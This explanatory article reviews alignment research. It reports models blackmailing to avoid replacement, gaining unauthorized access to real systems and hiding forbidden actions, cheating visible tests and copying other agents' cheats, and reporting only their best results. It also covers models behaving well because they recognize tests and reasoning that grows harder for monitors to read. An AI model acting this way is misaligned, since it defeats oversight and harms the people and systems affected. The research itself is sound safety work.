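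Training on dilemmas like those in the test produced a good score on the test, 1%, but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can hide a problem without fixing much of it. After such training, the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

This has already happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on dilemmas like these, it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

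A second reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good scores is that the model had become much better at recognizing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was partly why the model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. When researchers subtracted an internal vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly corrected for the recognition, so the rate without any recognition could be higher. The subtraction could also have affected the model's behavior in other ways, so 8% is a rough figure.

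### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most effective training data in the study looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, who manages cybersecurity for a power grid, explains that attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response. The current rule requires human approval for any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers and, rather than picking a number, suggests allowing immediate automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

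Training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit. These results are much better evidence of a real change, because an adviser in a chat has little in common with an agent that could blackmail someone.

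The quality of the advice strongly affected how often the model misbehaved. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

The test still somewhat influenced the method. The researchers compared many datasets by their test scores, and they started the advice dataset from a summary of the behavior that worried them. The audit result is therefore more convincing than the test score.

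### Documents, stories and unused tools

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't mention the blackmail test and the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens, and the benefit remained after reinforcement learning.

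The researchers also tried an even smaller change, adding tool descriptions to training conversations in which the model never needed a tool. Scores on the agent tests then improved faster during training, probably because the model stopped associating safe behavior only with plain chats.

These results are encouraging, but a 19% blackmail rate is still terrible. The model also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so a model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully adopting it. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

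Most of the experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues chose them because their initial training ended before the tests became public, so the models couldn't have read about the tests. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it's unclear whether the methods work as well on today's more capable models. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it hasn't systematically studied how the effect changes with scale. The researchers also don't expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

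### Teaching the reasons first

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the idea that a model should learn the reasons for good behavior before it sees examples. Their cheese experiment showed that documents can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples learned the intended values less strongly, so the documents and the examples each contributed.

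They then tried the method on a more serious problem, self-preservation. Their specification explains how fear of being replaced can distort judgment and includes Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models on documents about the specification, then on short chats that followed it. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent, encountered information that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do harm to prevent this. The table gives the average rates of misbehavior.

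| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the alignment training under study | 68% | 54% |
| Example chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example chats | 5% | 7% |

The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds, so the large differences are unlikely to be luck. The test format was also new to the models, which had trained on short chats, while the test involved long emails and tools. But the subject was familiar, because the specification deals with a model's reaction to being replaced and the test threatens the model with replacement. A harder test would have used a kind of misbehavior that the specification never mentions.

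The advantage also shrank with more training. Li and colleagues varied the number of example chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size and needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for a similar result, depending on the model and the type of example. But when Qwen3-32B trained on enough examples with written reasoning, its misbehavior approached zero even without the documents, so the test became too easy to show any difference. For some models, the documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

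Another experiment, by Li and colleagues, compared explaining rules to models with giving them more rules. It started with five rules and expanded them into two versions of equal length, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehavior, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this reasoning fell from 20% with the original five rules to 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with extra rules and 0% with explanations. This modestly supports Anthropic's view that models should understand the reasons for their rules, although it comes from researchers connected with Anthropic.

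OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

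### When training changes only part of the behavior

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This suggests that Kutasov and colleagues' best results aren't typical. It doesn't contradict their findings, because they singled out methods that generalized unusually well and found that the most obvious one didn't.

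Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents involving Claude models. In three, the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In the fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

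The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often customers would see such behavior. Anthropic blames its own operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Evaluations had already found both tendencies, which Anthropic described in earlier system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), but the models still behaved this way when it mattered.

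### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents' actions can also change how a model behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 2 to be 5. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by writing code that returns 5 for that one input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

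Vaid tested agents with the same weights and the same rule against cheating in three situations. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In teams, 4% of agents cheated when the record showed only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

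Testing this model by itself ten thousand times would have given a very precise cheating rate, but that rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 13 for an agent that saw an accepted cheat. A statistical bound holds only for cases like those tested, and a few lines in a shared file were enough to make this case different.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents had a team and an empty record but not the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

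Catching a cheat didn't fully undo its effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted.

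Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spread much more when the record marked it as accepted. Or the record may show agents how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The largest experiment linked agents into 12 networks of 256. Each network had one planted cheater, every agent could see the work of six neighbors, and no submission had a label. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the overall share ended at 12% instead of 30%.

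Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that its cheating rate in this setting is below about 4%. But most of Vaid's experiments reused 14 problems six times each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

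The effect didn't last long either. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the big networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

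In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so it's hard to say how common this is in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. But the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the foundation says it isn't yet clear how strong the effect is.

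### How much audits can add

Advocates of broad training can point to successes in these studies. A model trained to give advice became less likely to blackmail anyone, even though nobody had listed the situations in which blackmail might happen. But developers had to check their models' behavior to learn where the training had worked and where it hadn't.

An audit is most useful when it covers situations not used in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Claude could see its scores on several public tests for each problem. The researchers then checked its best methods on a test Claude hadn't seen and on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through long, adversarial conversations. The improvements carried over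 to both, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

This looks inconsistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on cases like the test didn't help on separate audits. The results probably differ because Claude had to improve scores on several tests of the same problem at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one test. The methods also left some problems far from solved, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

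A test can lose value even if the model never trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 50 training methods, all of which leave a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each model through the same kind of audit with 100 scenarios. A single model has about a 4% chance of failing at most once. But if the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 50 models will fail at most once. A developer who picks that model and reports its score will claim a failure rate of 1% or less, when the real rate is 5%. A fresh audit, run once on the chosen model, would usually expose the mistake. If the developer then uses that audit to choose between new methods, the next chosen model will need another fresh audit.

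The people or programs running the tests can cheat too. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude sometimes steals test answers or reports only its best results. The company says a monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the automated research. It is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

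Newer models' written reasoning may be less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such methods can detect when a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

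If nobody has thought to look for a failure, an audit can find it only by chance. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them.
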